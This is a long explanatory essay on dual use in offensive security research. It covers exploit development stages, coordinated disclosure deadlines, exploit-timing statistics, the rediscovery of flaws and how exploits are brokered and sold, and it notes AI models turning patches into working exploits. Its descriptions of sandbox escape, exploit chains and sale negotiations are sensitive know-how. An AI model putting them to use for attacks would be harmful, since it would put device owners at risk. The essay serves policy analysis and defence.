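# Dual use in offensive security research, and how researchers, brokers and buyers are vetted

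## What vulnerability research produces and who uses it

Offensive security research involves finding flaws in software and hardware and building the means to use them. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the product's maker did not intend to allow, such as reading another person's messages or running a program on a stranger's phone. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed, and practitioners also use the term for an exploit of one. "Zero" refers to the number of days the vendor has had to write a fix.

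Vulnerability research is done by independent researchers and amateurs, small academic and commercial teams, groups inside large technology companies, and governments, according to *Bugs in the System* (Wilson, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a primer for policymakers. Many learn the craft in hacking contests and *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities within stated rules. Defensive firms and firms that build attacks for governments both recruit there, according to DeSombre Bernsen's *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), a study of how the United States and China acquire hacking tools. Experts she interviewed guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find a zero-day and write the exploit for it, and that the number who could learn to do it well is in the low hundreds.

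The same skills, and often the same files, serve both protection and harm, a property called *dual use*. For example, a fuzzer feeds a program huge amounts of malformed input until something breaks. *Incalmo* (2025), a paper about an automated attack tool, points out that defenders can patch the bugs a fuzzer finds and attackers can exploit them. Nobody can tell which use is intended by looking at the fuzzer. This is why there is interest in *vetting*, which means checking a person's or organisation's identity, past, skills and ties before giving access.

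### From a target to a working attack

Vulnerability researchers start by choosing a target. Software that processes data from strangers without any action by the device's owner is very valuable to attackers, so it deserves close scrutiny from defenders. For this reason, Project Zero (2026), a team of vulnerability researchers at Google, examined a Dolby audio decoder. Google's messaging app transcribes incoming audio clips before anyone opens them, so an attack through the decoder would need no click from the victim.

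Researchers find the flaw by running tools such as fuzzers or by reading code, which DeSombre Bernsen describes as slow manual work on anything from hundreds to millions of lines. The search itself can be short. One team member found the Dolby flaw in less than two days, though Project Zero (2026) counts roughly three weeks of preparation before that.

The next product is a *proof-of-concept exploit*, or PoC, which is code written to show that someone can exploit a vulnerability. The term causes a good deal of confusion because it covers everything from an input that crashes a program to a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses it in the narrow sense, for code that shows that an attacker can reach the bug but not whether the attacker could do any harm with it. Project Zero's first PoC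 for the Dolby flaw only crashed the decoder.

Most of the difficulty lies between causing a crash and taking control of the machine, so a crash is little evidence of whether the person who caused it could have gone further. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the process into five tiers. The attacker's input reaches the faulty lines, then makes them misbehave, then gives limited but repeatable control over the program's memory. On a well-defended target, that control is confined to a *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to contain damage. The attacker has to escape the sandbox, and only then can run code of his or her own choosing. Lee and Brumley gave AI models 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' programs in the Chrome browser, together with the fixes. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models routinely triggered crashes, but only one of them took control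 of V8, on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not open to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41.

An exploit that has worked once for a researcher is not yet reliable enough for a spy or a thief to depend on. DeSombre Bernsen describes a testing stage that covers questions like how many versions of the product the exploit works on and whether the owner notices when it fails. She adds that the longer testing goes on, the more likely the vendor is to find and fix the flaw first. The end product is a *weaponised exploit*, one reliable and automatic enough for real operations. Her interviewees said the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product. Project Zero estimates eight person-weeks for exploiting the Dolby flaw and three weeks for a basic exploit of a second flaw. The team was surprised at how little time that was, but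 it was building a demonstration for one phone model, and a paying customer would probably have asked for more.

Project Zero needed the second flaw because phones isolate each program. An attacker who breaks the decoder controls only the decoder, and needs another exploit to reach the core of the operating system. A sequence of exploits like this is called an *exploit chain*. Project Zero's chain had two exploits, but *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, reports several chains with three or more. A firm that lacks one of the exploits it needs may buy it from an *exploit broker*, a person or firm that buys exploits and resells them, usually to governments. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with a finished chain, someone still has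 to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### One flaw, four recipients

Suppose a researcher, Mara, finds a flaw in the decoder that a phone uses to open incoming videos. Her work, which fits in one folder, includes a video that crashes the decoder, an exploit developed from that crash, and a second exploit that takes over the rest of the phone.

She might send the folder to the phone's vendor. The usual practice is *coordinated disclosure*, in which she reports the flaw privately and keeps it secret until it is fixed or an agreed period ends, then publishes. The vendor's engineers run her exploit on their own phones to confirm the flaw and later to check that the fix holds, so the owner of the target has agreed to the attack. The flaw still stays open for a while. Google's Project Zero told Dolby of a flaw on 26 June 2025 and published on 15 October. Samsung was the first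 phone maker to ship a fix, 139 days after the report. Google's own Pixel phones got one 54 days later, when the flaw had been public for 82 days.

Security patches are also dual use, though they are about as purely defensive as anything this field produces. A flaw can still be dangerous after it is fixed, because anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one and see where the flaw was. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the Firefox browser, and it produced eight working exploits in about twelve hours.

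In another case, Mara works for a penetration testing firm, which breaks into systems at their owners' request, and a hospital has hired it. She sends the video to phones that the hospital issues to its staff, gets in, sees which patient records she can reach from there, and writes a report. She has the same folder, plus a document called the rules of engagement, which names the phones, the dates and the systems she must leave alone. The hospital gives this permission, but the phone's maker may not know about the test or the flaw. If the firm keeps the flaw secret to use for its next client, every other owner of the phone stays exposed.

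A broker would pay for the folder on condition that Mara tells no one else. The broker would then sell it to a government agency, which might use it on suspected smugglers or another country's diplomats. The agency may have legal authority under a warrant or statute, but the people whose phones it enters have not consented. The exploits would have to stay secret indefinitely, because a fix would stop them from working. Someone involved will want them to work on more phone models and be harder to notice when they fail. Mara would also lose track of who has them. DeSombre Bernsen found that sellers do not know whether their work has gone to several governments, and buyers often do not know who wrote what they bought.

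The criminal group acts without anyone's permission. It picks victims by what they have in their accounts and attaches a program that empties those accounts. It can keep the flaw secret only until it starts sending the video out in bulk, because an attack on thousands of phones is hard to hide. The thieves may therefore bring about a fix sooner than the government agency would.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone exploit kit, containing 23 exploits, through three users in 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it in narrowly targeted operations. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was serving it from hacked Ukrainian websites to selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on a large set of fake finance sites, which targeted any iPhone that visited. The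 delivery framework and exploits stayed the same, but the choice of victims changed, as did the final payload, which in the criminals' version searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. By then the kit did not work against up-to-date iPhones, but the criminals evidently found enough outdated ones to make it worthwhile. How the kit passed from one user to the next is unknown. The phone-security firm iVerify called it the first mass exploitation of iPhones that anyone had observed, according to The Hacker News (2026).

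Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. For the first time, they attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors than to states' own espionage groups. They attributed nine to financially motivated groups. These are only the detected cases, and a careful agency with a hard-to-detect exploit is the user least likely to appear among them.

A person who saw only Mara's folder could hardly tell which recipient she had in mind. An exploit's polish is a poor guide to its purpose, since a penetration tester also wants an exploit that will not break the hospital's phones, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given V8 flaw. Some code does carry hints. A module that steals wallet keys has few innocent explanations, and the Coruna kit stopped running if the phone's owner had switched on Lockdown Mode, Apple's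 setting for people who expect to be targets. But the parts that reveal a purpose come late and are easy to remove. Coruna's final program could even fetch new modules from its operators after the infection.

The usual labels for hackers and markets, white, grey and black, describe where a finding ends up. In Tenable's *A Look at the Vulnerability-to-Exploit Supply Chain*, a security vendor's sketch of the trade, all three markets begin with the same discovery, and an exploit passes through at least two of them before anyone attacks with it. Three things outside the folder separate Mara's four cases: whether the owner of the attacked phone agreed, who holds the code next, and whether anybody is working on a fix. None of these differences is clear-cut. The vendor and the spy both keep the secret for the first few months. The penetration tester attacks phones in daily use, just as the thief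 does. The agency may be acting lawfully without anyone's consent.

### Why defenders build attacks, and the case against it

Defenders have good reasons to write attack code, even though it is hard to keep out of attackers' hands. McDaniel and Koushanfar (2023) give several in *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0*, a research agenda for the US National Science Foundation. Writing attacks shows which defences work, helps the people who design defences understand the threats they face, and helps vendors, who receive more bug reports than their staff can handle, decide what to fix first. Their main example is kCTF, a Google programme that pays outsiders for exploits that get past its newest protections. Google studies each exploit and strengthens the protections, so the outsiders have to find another way in. It pays even for exploits for flaws that are already public, because it wants to learn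 the technique.

The Dolby case is a fair test of the argument about what to fix first. Project Zero built the full attack because vendors and other researchers had doubted that such flaws were exploitable. The exploit showed that they were, but it did little to speed up the fix. Android rated the flaw Moderate, while Samsung rated it Critical. Dolby's advisory still described mostly crashes and restarts, even though Project Zero had already sent technical details of the exploit. Android has since started rating flaws of this type Critical. When the team looked at the next Pixel model, it found another serious flaw in two hours, and Google fixed that one in 71 days. According to Project Zero (2026), this was the first Android driver flaw reported by the same researcher to be fixed within 90 days. This is modest progress, and the exploit was probably only one cause.

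*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders who avoid offensive work may be unprepared for adversaries who do it anyway, but that this work should stay inside secure, well-governed research environments.

The opposing view is that anyone who builds an attack adds to what attackers can do. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, start from the unequal resources of attackers and defenders. On their view, research that makes attacks cheaper is alarming even if it is not scientifically new, and a tool should stay unpublished if it lowers the barrier for malicious use much more than it helps defence. They compare the field with biology, where an attacker has to pay for a laboratory, whereas an AI model that can attack costs very little to start using and almost nothing to spread.

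Several facts already mentioned, especially those about Coruna, fit this view. Project Zero adapted its Dolby exploit to the newer Pixel mostly by updating values that differ between phone models, so whoever obtains one good exploit gets a head start on the next. Theft is a risk even for researchers who never sell anything. DeSombre Bernsen reports that North Korea has been targeting vulnerability researchers around the world since 2022 to steal their tools.

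The effect of vulnerability research depends heavily on whether someone else would have found the flaw anyway. A *bug collision* occurs when researchers independently discover the same vulnerability. DeSombre Bernsen says collisions are becoming more common because a handful of companies make most of the products in use. If DeSombre Bernsen is right, Mara's report to the vendor stops people she doesn't know from exploiting the same flaw. If collisions are rare, her exploit creates a capability that others would probably not have had, and the outcome depends on who gets it and how quickly a fix reaches people's phones. Publishing the code intensifies the dispute because defenders and attackers receive it at the same time.

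### The person, the recipient and the act

Anyone deciding whether to trust Mara therefore needs to look at something other than her code. They can check Mara herself, who receives the code, or what is done with it.

Checking a person means looking at her identity, history, abilities and ties. The most formal version is a *security clearance*, a government's decision that a person may access classified information. Such a check can catch a false name or a criminal record, but it cannot distinguish the four cases, because Mara is the same woman in all of them. A skill test cannot distinguish them either. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive abilities with their defensive counterparts, such as writing malware with writing security tools, and the abilities in each pair require much the same knowledge.

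Checking the recipient means assessing who will hold the exploit next and what they are likely to do with it. This distinguishes the vendor from the broker, and a broker with government customers from a gang. Mara can investigate the broker, and the broker can investigate the agency, but neither can easily see what happens two sales later.

Checking the act means examining which device somebody accesses, with whose permission and within what limits, and what happens to the finding afterwards. The hospital's rules of engagement are one such check. Legal protections for *good-faith research* are another. This is security testing done to improve security and in a way meant to avoid harm, as defined by the relevant law or policy. The act comes closest to what separates the four cases, but it is also the hardest thing to check in advance. The hospital can log what Mara does on its network, but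 it can't see what she does with the folder that remains on her own desk after the contract ends.

In practice, institutions combine the three. A *trusted access programme*, an AI company's scheme that loosens a model's cyber restrictions for verified users, starts by vetting the person or their employer. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also monitor what the person does with it as it happens, which a broker cannot do after handing over a file.

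## What publishing exploit code does for defenders and attackers

If Mara reports the flaw she found to the phone's vendor, she still has to decide what to do with the exploit. She can keep it private, describe the flaw in words, or publish the code.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Mara finds the vendor's official contact for security bugs and sends a technical description, ideally with a PoC. The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and ship it, sometimes with her help. The flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue used across the industry. The vendor publishes an advisory, and Mara publishes her findings.

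The main dispute is over who sets the publication date. Project Zero (2019) writes in its policy FAQ that its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline, after which it publishes whether or not a fix exists.

Under the version of Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* in force since 13 November 2026, the team publishes a flaw's details 90 days after the vendor receives the report, whether or not the vendor has shipped a fix. The policy gives the example of a vendor that ships a fix on day 47, where the details still come out on day 90. Within about a week of the report, the team announces the vendor, the product and the date, but no details, a step that Willis (2025) introduced. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days. The team publishes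 sooner if the vendor asks or if someone else has already revealed the details. It has granted extensions five times in twelve years.

Project Zero's deadline for vendors to fix a flaw will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) gives two reasons in *Policy and Disclosure*. First, under the previous policy, if a vendor met the deadline, the team withheld details for another 30 days while users installed the fix. AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch so fast that this delay protects almost no one. Second, the team finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. The team chose a gradual schedule because vendors objected that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. Vendors also worried that engineers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious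 ones, or that some vendors would give up on meeting the deadline.

Thirty days is very short compared with the Dolby case, where the 2028 rule would have made the details public 109 days before Samsung shipped its fix. The team's record suggests that vendors respond to deadlines. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, and one vendor had become 40% faster over seven years. These are the team's own figures, though, and the team is famous and backed by Google. It acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports at the expense of others, so Mara, writing from a private email address, may not get the same attention.

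### What each side gets from public code

Vendors can test a patch with an exploit that Mara sends them privately, and rerun the exploit on later versions to check whether the flaw has returned. *PoCGen* (2026), a paper on generating exploits automatically, lists these uses and adds that vulnerability reports often lack a proof-of-concept exploit.

Publishing exploit code helps defenders whom Mara has never met. In March 2024 the software company JetBrains fixed a flaw that let strangers bypass the login to TeamCity, a server program that companies use to build and release software. Splunk, a log-analysis firm, ran a public exploit against its own copy of TeamCity and saw a new user account appear. It then used TeamCity's logs to write searches that help customers find break-ins (*Security Insights*, 2024). VulnCheck's team reviewed roughly 20,000 exploits in 2025, according to *Death by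 20k PoCs* (2026). The team runs exploits on test machines, writes detections and then tries to evade them. An opinion piece in SC Media (2026) argues that AI models can now turn a published exploit into detection rules within seconds, which would make publication more useful to defenders than before.

Much public exploit code is poor, however. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, describe proof-of-concept exploits as scattered across many sites, written in different styles and difficult to reproduce. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025 and linked much of the year's growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Some public repositories also contain malware disguised as exploit code. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *SecurePoC*, judged about 2.5% of the GitHub repositories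 they studied likely to be malicious, so a defender who runs code from one in a hurry may infect the machine they meant to protect.

Published exploit code benefits attackers mainly by saving them work. Bejtlich, a security strategist who used to run an incident response team, makes this case from the defenders' side in *Security community tools help intruders*. Penetration testers and researchers release attack tools for free, so intruders save the cost of developing their own. He also argues that public tools make *attribution*, or establishing who carried out an attack, harder. If only one group has a tool, finding it on a hacked server is a clue to who was there, but finding a tool that anyone can download is very little help. Finally, he argues that publication leads to proliferation, because it gives every criminal a technique that may previously have been limited to a few top groups,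 which attack a limited number of targets.

Bejtlich is mostly concerned with complete attack tools. Project Zero defends its own PoCs by arguing that they are usually one part of an exploit chain and need substantial further work before anyone can attack with them, and that anyone able to do that work could have found another flaw anyway. This argument was good when the work took a rare specialist months, but it is weaker now that AI models can turn patches into working exploits within hours, as Mythos Preview did for Firefox.

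### What exploit developers say about their choices

For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs). The researchers recruited through social media, conferences, colleagues' recommendations and the participants' own contacts. Thirty-three people filled in a registration form, and others came through professional networks. The interviewees came from five continents, and all had built at least one PoC from start to finish. Most worked as penetration testers.

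The interviews usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers checked many of the participants' claims against public records, such as advisories that credited them, and some participants demonstrated their exploits on a shared screen. When a confidentiality agreement prevented this, the researchers could only judge whether the account was detailed and consistent. Two of the researchers then independently labelled all 16 transcripts with themes from a shared list. Their agreement was 0.857 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This score is high, but it measures only whether the two readers saw the same themes, so the participants could still have been wrong or lying.

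Participants disagreed about what counts as a proof of concept (PoC). Some accepted a crash, while one counted only automated code that anyone can run with the same result. Another said that "the most fun is to write a weaponized Proof of Concept". The researchers use the term *motivational ambivalence* for the way pride in the work leads someone to finish an exploit properly, which also makes it more useful to attackers.

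The paper's title comes from a participant who compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill someone. On this view, the tool is neutral and the user is responsible for what happens. Al Alsadi and colleagues see the argument as a way for developers to place responsibility elsewhere and keep working. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because even if the tool is neutral, the researcher controls when the code comes out and who gets it first. Other participants act as though they accept this. One publishes only after users have had months to patch, and another holds back weaponised exploits for a year or two.

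One participant had helped make a full exploit that "ended up in the wrong hands" and affected several organisations. He distanced himself from the work afterwards.

Vendors' behaviour affected what participants did with their code. One man reported a flaw to Microsoft, felt ignored and put his script on the web. He said a patch arrived three days later. Another tried to warn a maker of smart lights, which told him to go away. He also avoids mentioning a deadline in his first message to a vendor, because he thinks vendors respond to threats by involving lawyers. A third rarely gives vendors his real exploit code, because he has heard of submissions turning up online within days.

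The 16 interviews by Al Alsadi and colleagues suggest that a silent or hostile vendor can lead a researcher who reported a flaw privately to publish an exploit for it. They conclude that vendor responsiveness is the primary determinant of disclosure decisions, but 16 interviews can't show that one cause outweighs the others. The Microsoft story is one man's recollection, and a patch that appears after three days may already have been in progress. They also count the smart lights as a case of publishing to pressure the vendor, but in the words they quote, the participant never says he published anything.

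The man in the study who published the Microsoft script changed his behavior over time, so anyone vetting him would have had to reach different conclusions in different years. He used to sell exploits but has stopped. He said that he had grown, and that reporting flaws publicly might even lead to a job at a company like Facebook. Earlier, he had kept a flaw in Facebook's chat to himself and used it for about two months, until Facebook fixed it. He had also discussed a partial flaw in a Microsoft website with an anonymous community, where another member turned it into a full attack and, by his account, took servers down for two or three minutes.

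All 16 participants were men, although the researchers had tried to recruit women. Almost all the evidence about the participants' motives is self-reported, and people describing their own ethics to a university researcher have reason to flatter themselves. Recruiting through professional networks also favours talkative people with respectable jobs, and someone who still sells to criminals would be unlikely to volunteer. The researchers point out that 95% of their detailed themes had appeared by the twelfth interview, so more interviews with similar people would probably have added little, but people who did not take part might have said something quite different.

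### How soon attacks follow

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, saw attempts to exploit a flaw in TeamCity at 19:45 UTC on 4 March 2024, 22 minutes after someone had published a proof-of-concept exploit. Tremante, Zejnilovic and Newcomb (2024) give this as an example in *Application Security report*. The figure covers only the first attempts that Cloudflare noticed, whether or not any succeeded. Al Alsadi and colleagues, citing a 2024 article on the news site BleepingComputer, open their paper with the broader claim that attackers have begun to exploit flaws within 22 minutes of disclosure. They call this a dramatic reduction from an earlier average of one hour and seven minutes, but they are comparing a single fast case with an average.

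Coordinated disclosure also failed in this case. According to SecurityWeek, JetBrains did not tell Rapid7, the security firm that had reported the flaw, when it would release the fix, because it wanted customers to patch before the details came out. Rapid7, which strongly opposes silent patching, published its findings soon after the fix. Recorded Future's *CVE Monthly* (2024) puts the gap at five hours. After that, anyone who could copy a script could attack customers who had not yet patched.

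Broader measurements use different start and end points. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws for which the security firm VulnCheck first recorded evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* measures how long flaws take to reach the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated.

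| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremante and colleagues | PoC published | First attempts on Cloudflare's network | 22 minutes, for one flaw in 2024 |
| Garrity | CVE entry published | First evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Median of 8.5 days, falling to 5.0 in 2025 |
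| Kutscher | Patch released | First exploitation | Mean of about −7 days in 2025 |

The negative number means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Because the average includes zero-days, flaws that attackers had used for months before anyone noticed can lower it a lot.

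The five-day and 80-day figures differ partly because the sources count different flaws. VulnCheck's list is much longer than CISA's and includes old flaws that attackers start using years later. Of 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its own decoy machines, CISA had listed 12.

All three of the broader measures suggest that attacks are getting faster, but Garrity's other figures are less alarming. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 23.6% of exploited flaws in 2024 had evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication. That share rose to about 29% in 2025 and fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Roughly 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in that half-year, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although the number of newly catalogued flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Most flaws never appear in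 these statistics, since VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new CVE entries.

Only Cloudflare's measurement starts when exploit code comes out. The other measurements show that defenders have less time than they used to, but not whether publishing code is the reason.

### Whether someone else would have found it

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. The best-known estimate of how often that happens comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), in which Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. Each year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile.

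If RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year holds steady, the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. At that rate, a researcher who waits out the embargo takes little risk, and a government that keeps an exploit for years takes away little protection that the public would otherwise have had. But RAND could count a rediscovery only when the other finder made the flaw public, so its figure would miss two spy agencies secretly holding the same exploit. Herr, Schneier and Morris, using public bug records in the same year, estimated yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20%.

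AI should increase the rate at which separate teams find the same flaws. Suppose a product has 1,000 findable flaws and two teams each find 50 of them at random. On average, 5% of one team's flaws will also be on the other's list. If AI lets each team find 500, the overlap rises to 50%. In practice, teams that use similar models probably search in similar places, which would raise the overlap further. If vendors fix flaws as quickly as the teams report them, fewer remain for both teams to find.

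Silvanovich, whose team searches for flaws every day, judges that AI has already increased the risk of several parties finding the same bug, but does not give a new rate of rediscovery. Garrity reports that of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers are known to have used 14, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for all flaws in that period. So the surge in discoveries had not yet led to a matching surge in attacks by mid-2026. These figures provide little evidence about rediscovery, since an attacker can find a flaw and save it for later.

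Many teams now use AI to search browsers, phones and operating systems for vulnerabilities. For these targets, the estimated rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year is almost certainly too low, and the estimated average exploit lifespan of 6.9 years too long. Nobody can say by how much without examining a private stockpile again. The old figures may be more accurate for obscure industrial equipment.

### The dispute over releasing attack tools

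The argument became heated in March 2021. On 2 March Microsoft patched several flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already using. About a week later, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a PoC for them on GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, citing its rules and the ongoing attacks. Some researchers objected that GitHub was suppressing research into its owner's product while hosting exploits for other companies' software. Others thought the removal was reasonable because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. In June GitHub changed its rules to explicitly allow dual-use security research, but kept the right to step in when someone uses the site to deliver an ongoing attack.

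The removal probably had little effect either way. The security firm ESET had already counted at least ten hacking groups exploiting the flaws, so the most capable attackers did not need Jang's code. Less capable attackers might have needed it, and this is Bejtlich's point about proliferation, but other exploits for the flaws came out within days.

The best statistical support for Bejtlich's side is an older study, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*. When someone released exploit code before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation, across six times as many organisations. Much of this is probably selection, since researchers write exploits for the same widespread, serious flaws that attackers want. Some code also becomes public because attacks have already started.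 Even so, a factor of 15 is large enough that publishing code seems likely to have some effect, especially on how widely attacks spread.

However, Mandiant's analysis of 138 flaws exploited in 2023 found no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. VulnCheck reports that about a third of the 2025 flaws used by ransomware gangs still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The gangs had either written their own exploits or bought them privately. Public code is not necessary for an attack, but it may still help attackers who cannot write or buy their own.

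The evidence that publication speeds up defence is also mixed. Splunk's searches and VulnCheck's detections show that defenders use public exploits. But Cyentia found that organisations took longer to fix flaws whose exploits had come out early, 63 days compared with 53, and that detection signatures for those flaws arrived later. Difficult fixes could explain some of this, since a vendor struggling with a patch is more likely to miss a researcher's deadline. Project Zero's record is better evidence that pressure works, but that pressure comes from a fixed publication date. A vendor that fixes a flaw on day 80 has reacted to the prospect of disclosure, before any code is public.

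The case against releasing a working exploit is therefore strongest before a patch exists, when users can do little to protect themselves. Once a patch is out, withholding the code delays attackers less than it used to, because an attacker with a capable model can rebuild the exploit from the patch. Withholding it may still protect the many people who have not yet installed the patch from attackers who lack such a model. Bejtlich himself accepts that researchers will not keep their tools private, and he concedes much of their defence. He asks them to publish ways of detecting and blocking each new tool along with it. Mara could do that with little extra work, since she knows better than anyone what traces her exploit leaves.

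## How exploits are sold and how buyer and seller check each other

Suppose Mara decides to sell her phone exploit. She and the buyer will probably be strangers, and the exploit loses most of its value if the wrong person sees it. Each has very little information for deciding how far to trust the other.

Outsiders know this trade mainly from a few insiders' accounts and one large leak. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes two sales that Charlie Miller attempted after five years at the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2015 intruders leaked the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses those emails to trace how the company bought exploits. The prices in both accounts are out of date, but people in the trade described many of the same difficulties to DeSombre Bernsen in 2024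 and 2025.

### Finding a buyer without giving the flaw away

Few buyers advertised in 2007, so Miller had to use personal contacts. A friend who knew more government agencies than he did helped him sell his first exploit and took 10% of the price. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees say a seller still needs either an existing government contract to sell through or an introduction to the right official. Researchers without government connections usually go to a broker.

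Buyers also approach researchers, and some lie about who they are. According to DeSombre Bernsen, researchers often report that foreign intelligence officers solicit them at security conferences while claiming to work for one of the Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

Once Mara finds an interested buyer, she has to describe the exploit. The buyer will want to know which phones it works on, whether the owner has to tap anything and how often it fails. Every answer makes the flaw easier to find without her. In Miller's example, a researcher offers a reliable exploit for WU-FTPD, a file server program, and mentions that it works without logging in and relies on a stack overflow, a common type of memory error. Very little of the program runs before login, so a competent buyer could search that part for that kind of error and pay nothing. Naming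 the oldest affected version is also risky, since the buyer can look at what changed in it.

Brokers take the same risk with many readers at once. Netragard, a US broker, emailed its clients short descriptions of what it had for sale. In April 2015 it offered an Internet Explorer exploit, built from five to seven bugs, for $80,000. Tsyrklevich thinks a reader might have been able to reconstruct some of the bugs from the description. AI models that can rebuild an exploit from a patch can probably work from a smaller hint than a human reader needed in 2015, so Mara should say less than those sellers could.

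### Why neither side can safely go first

The buyer will then want proof. If Mara attacks her own phone, the buyer can't tell whether she tampered with it beforehand. If she attacks the buyer's phone, the buyer can save the video file as it arrives. A buyer who receives the code before paying can turn her down and use it anyway, while a buyer who pays first may get something that doesn't work. A contract is little help if they are in different countries.

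Miller's partial solution is for the buyer and seller to meet. The buyer brings the operating system on discs and installs it on the seller's computer while the seller watches. The seller then attacks that computer over a cable and takes it home, so the buyer sees the result without getting a copy of the exploit. This is slow and expensive, and Miller concedes that a very skilled seller could still cheat with modified hardware.

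Miller's own first sale was much less careful. In the summer of 2005 he found a remotely exploitable flaw in a common Linux program. He first had to settle with the NSA whether it was classified, and that review lasted from November 2005 to July 2006. His friend then offered the exploit to several agencies. One bid $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that Miller suspected he had asked for too little. That agency required the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. On 11 August Miller handed over the code so that the agency's staff could try to adapt it.

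Two weeks later they were still trying, and Miller had not been paid and was no longer the only one with the exploit. He posted a *hash* of it to a public mailing list, in a message that pretended to be looking for another hacker. A hash is a short string that anyone with the file can compute, but that nobody can use to reconstruct the file, so Miller could later prove that he had possessed the exploit on that date. The hash could not make the agency pay, and the only threat he could make was to publish the flaw, which would have destroyed its value for both sides. On 28 August he accepted $50,000 whether or not the exploit worked on that version of Linux, and the agency paid on 8 September, four weeks after receiving the code.

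The $30,000 Miller gave up roughly measures how weak his position was. A seller who cared only about the average payout would take a certain $50,000 over a conditional $80,000 if he thought the chance of getting the $80,000 was below 62.5%. Miller doesn't say what odds he had in mind. He says the sale happened only because of his contacts, who got him to the right people and made the agency more willing to believe he would not resell the exploit.

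The second sale failed because it took too long. An acquaintance found a flaw in PowerPoint on 20 January 2007, and Miller helped him look for a buyer. Offers went as low as $5,000. Miller agreed on $12,000 with a foreign security company, which had wanted to speak to mutual contacts, and he was ready to send it the exploit before being paid. Then he learned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after its discovery.

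In the Hacking Team emails, too, the seller usually went first. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold the company exploits for Flash, a then-common browser add-on. Hacking Team had three days to test the first one. It proposed flying him to Milan to watch, but he let its staff test the exploit without him. The risk was probably reasonable, because Hacking Team was short of reliable suppliers and had good reason to keep him happy. Mara would have only one exploit to sell, so her buyer would not have the same reason to keep her happy.

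Testing can also lead to disputes over what the seller promised. Hacking Team found that an Adobe Reader exploit from Netragard failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. Netragard pointed out that the specification had never included Windows 8.1, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000. According to DeSombre Bernsen, government buyers sometimes require an outside party to test an exploit's reliability, and the tester may be a competitor who could steal the seller's methods.

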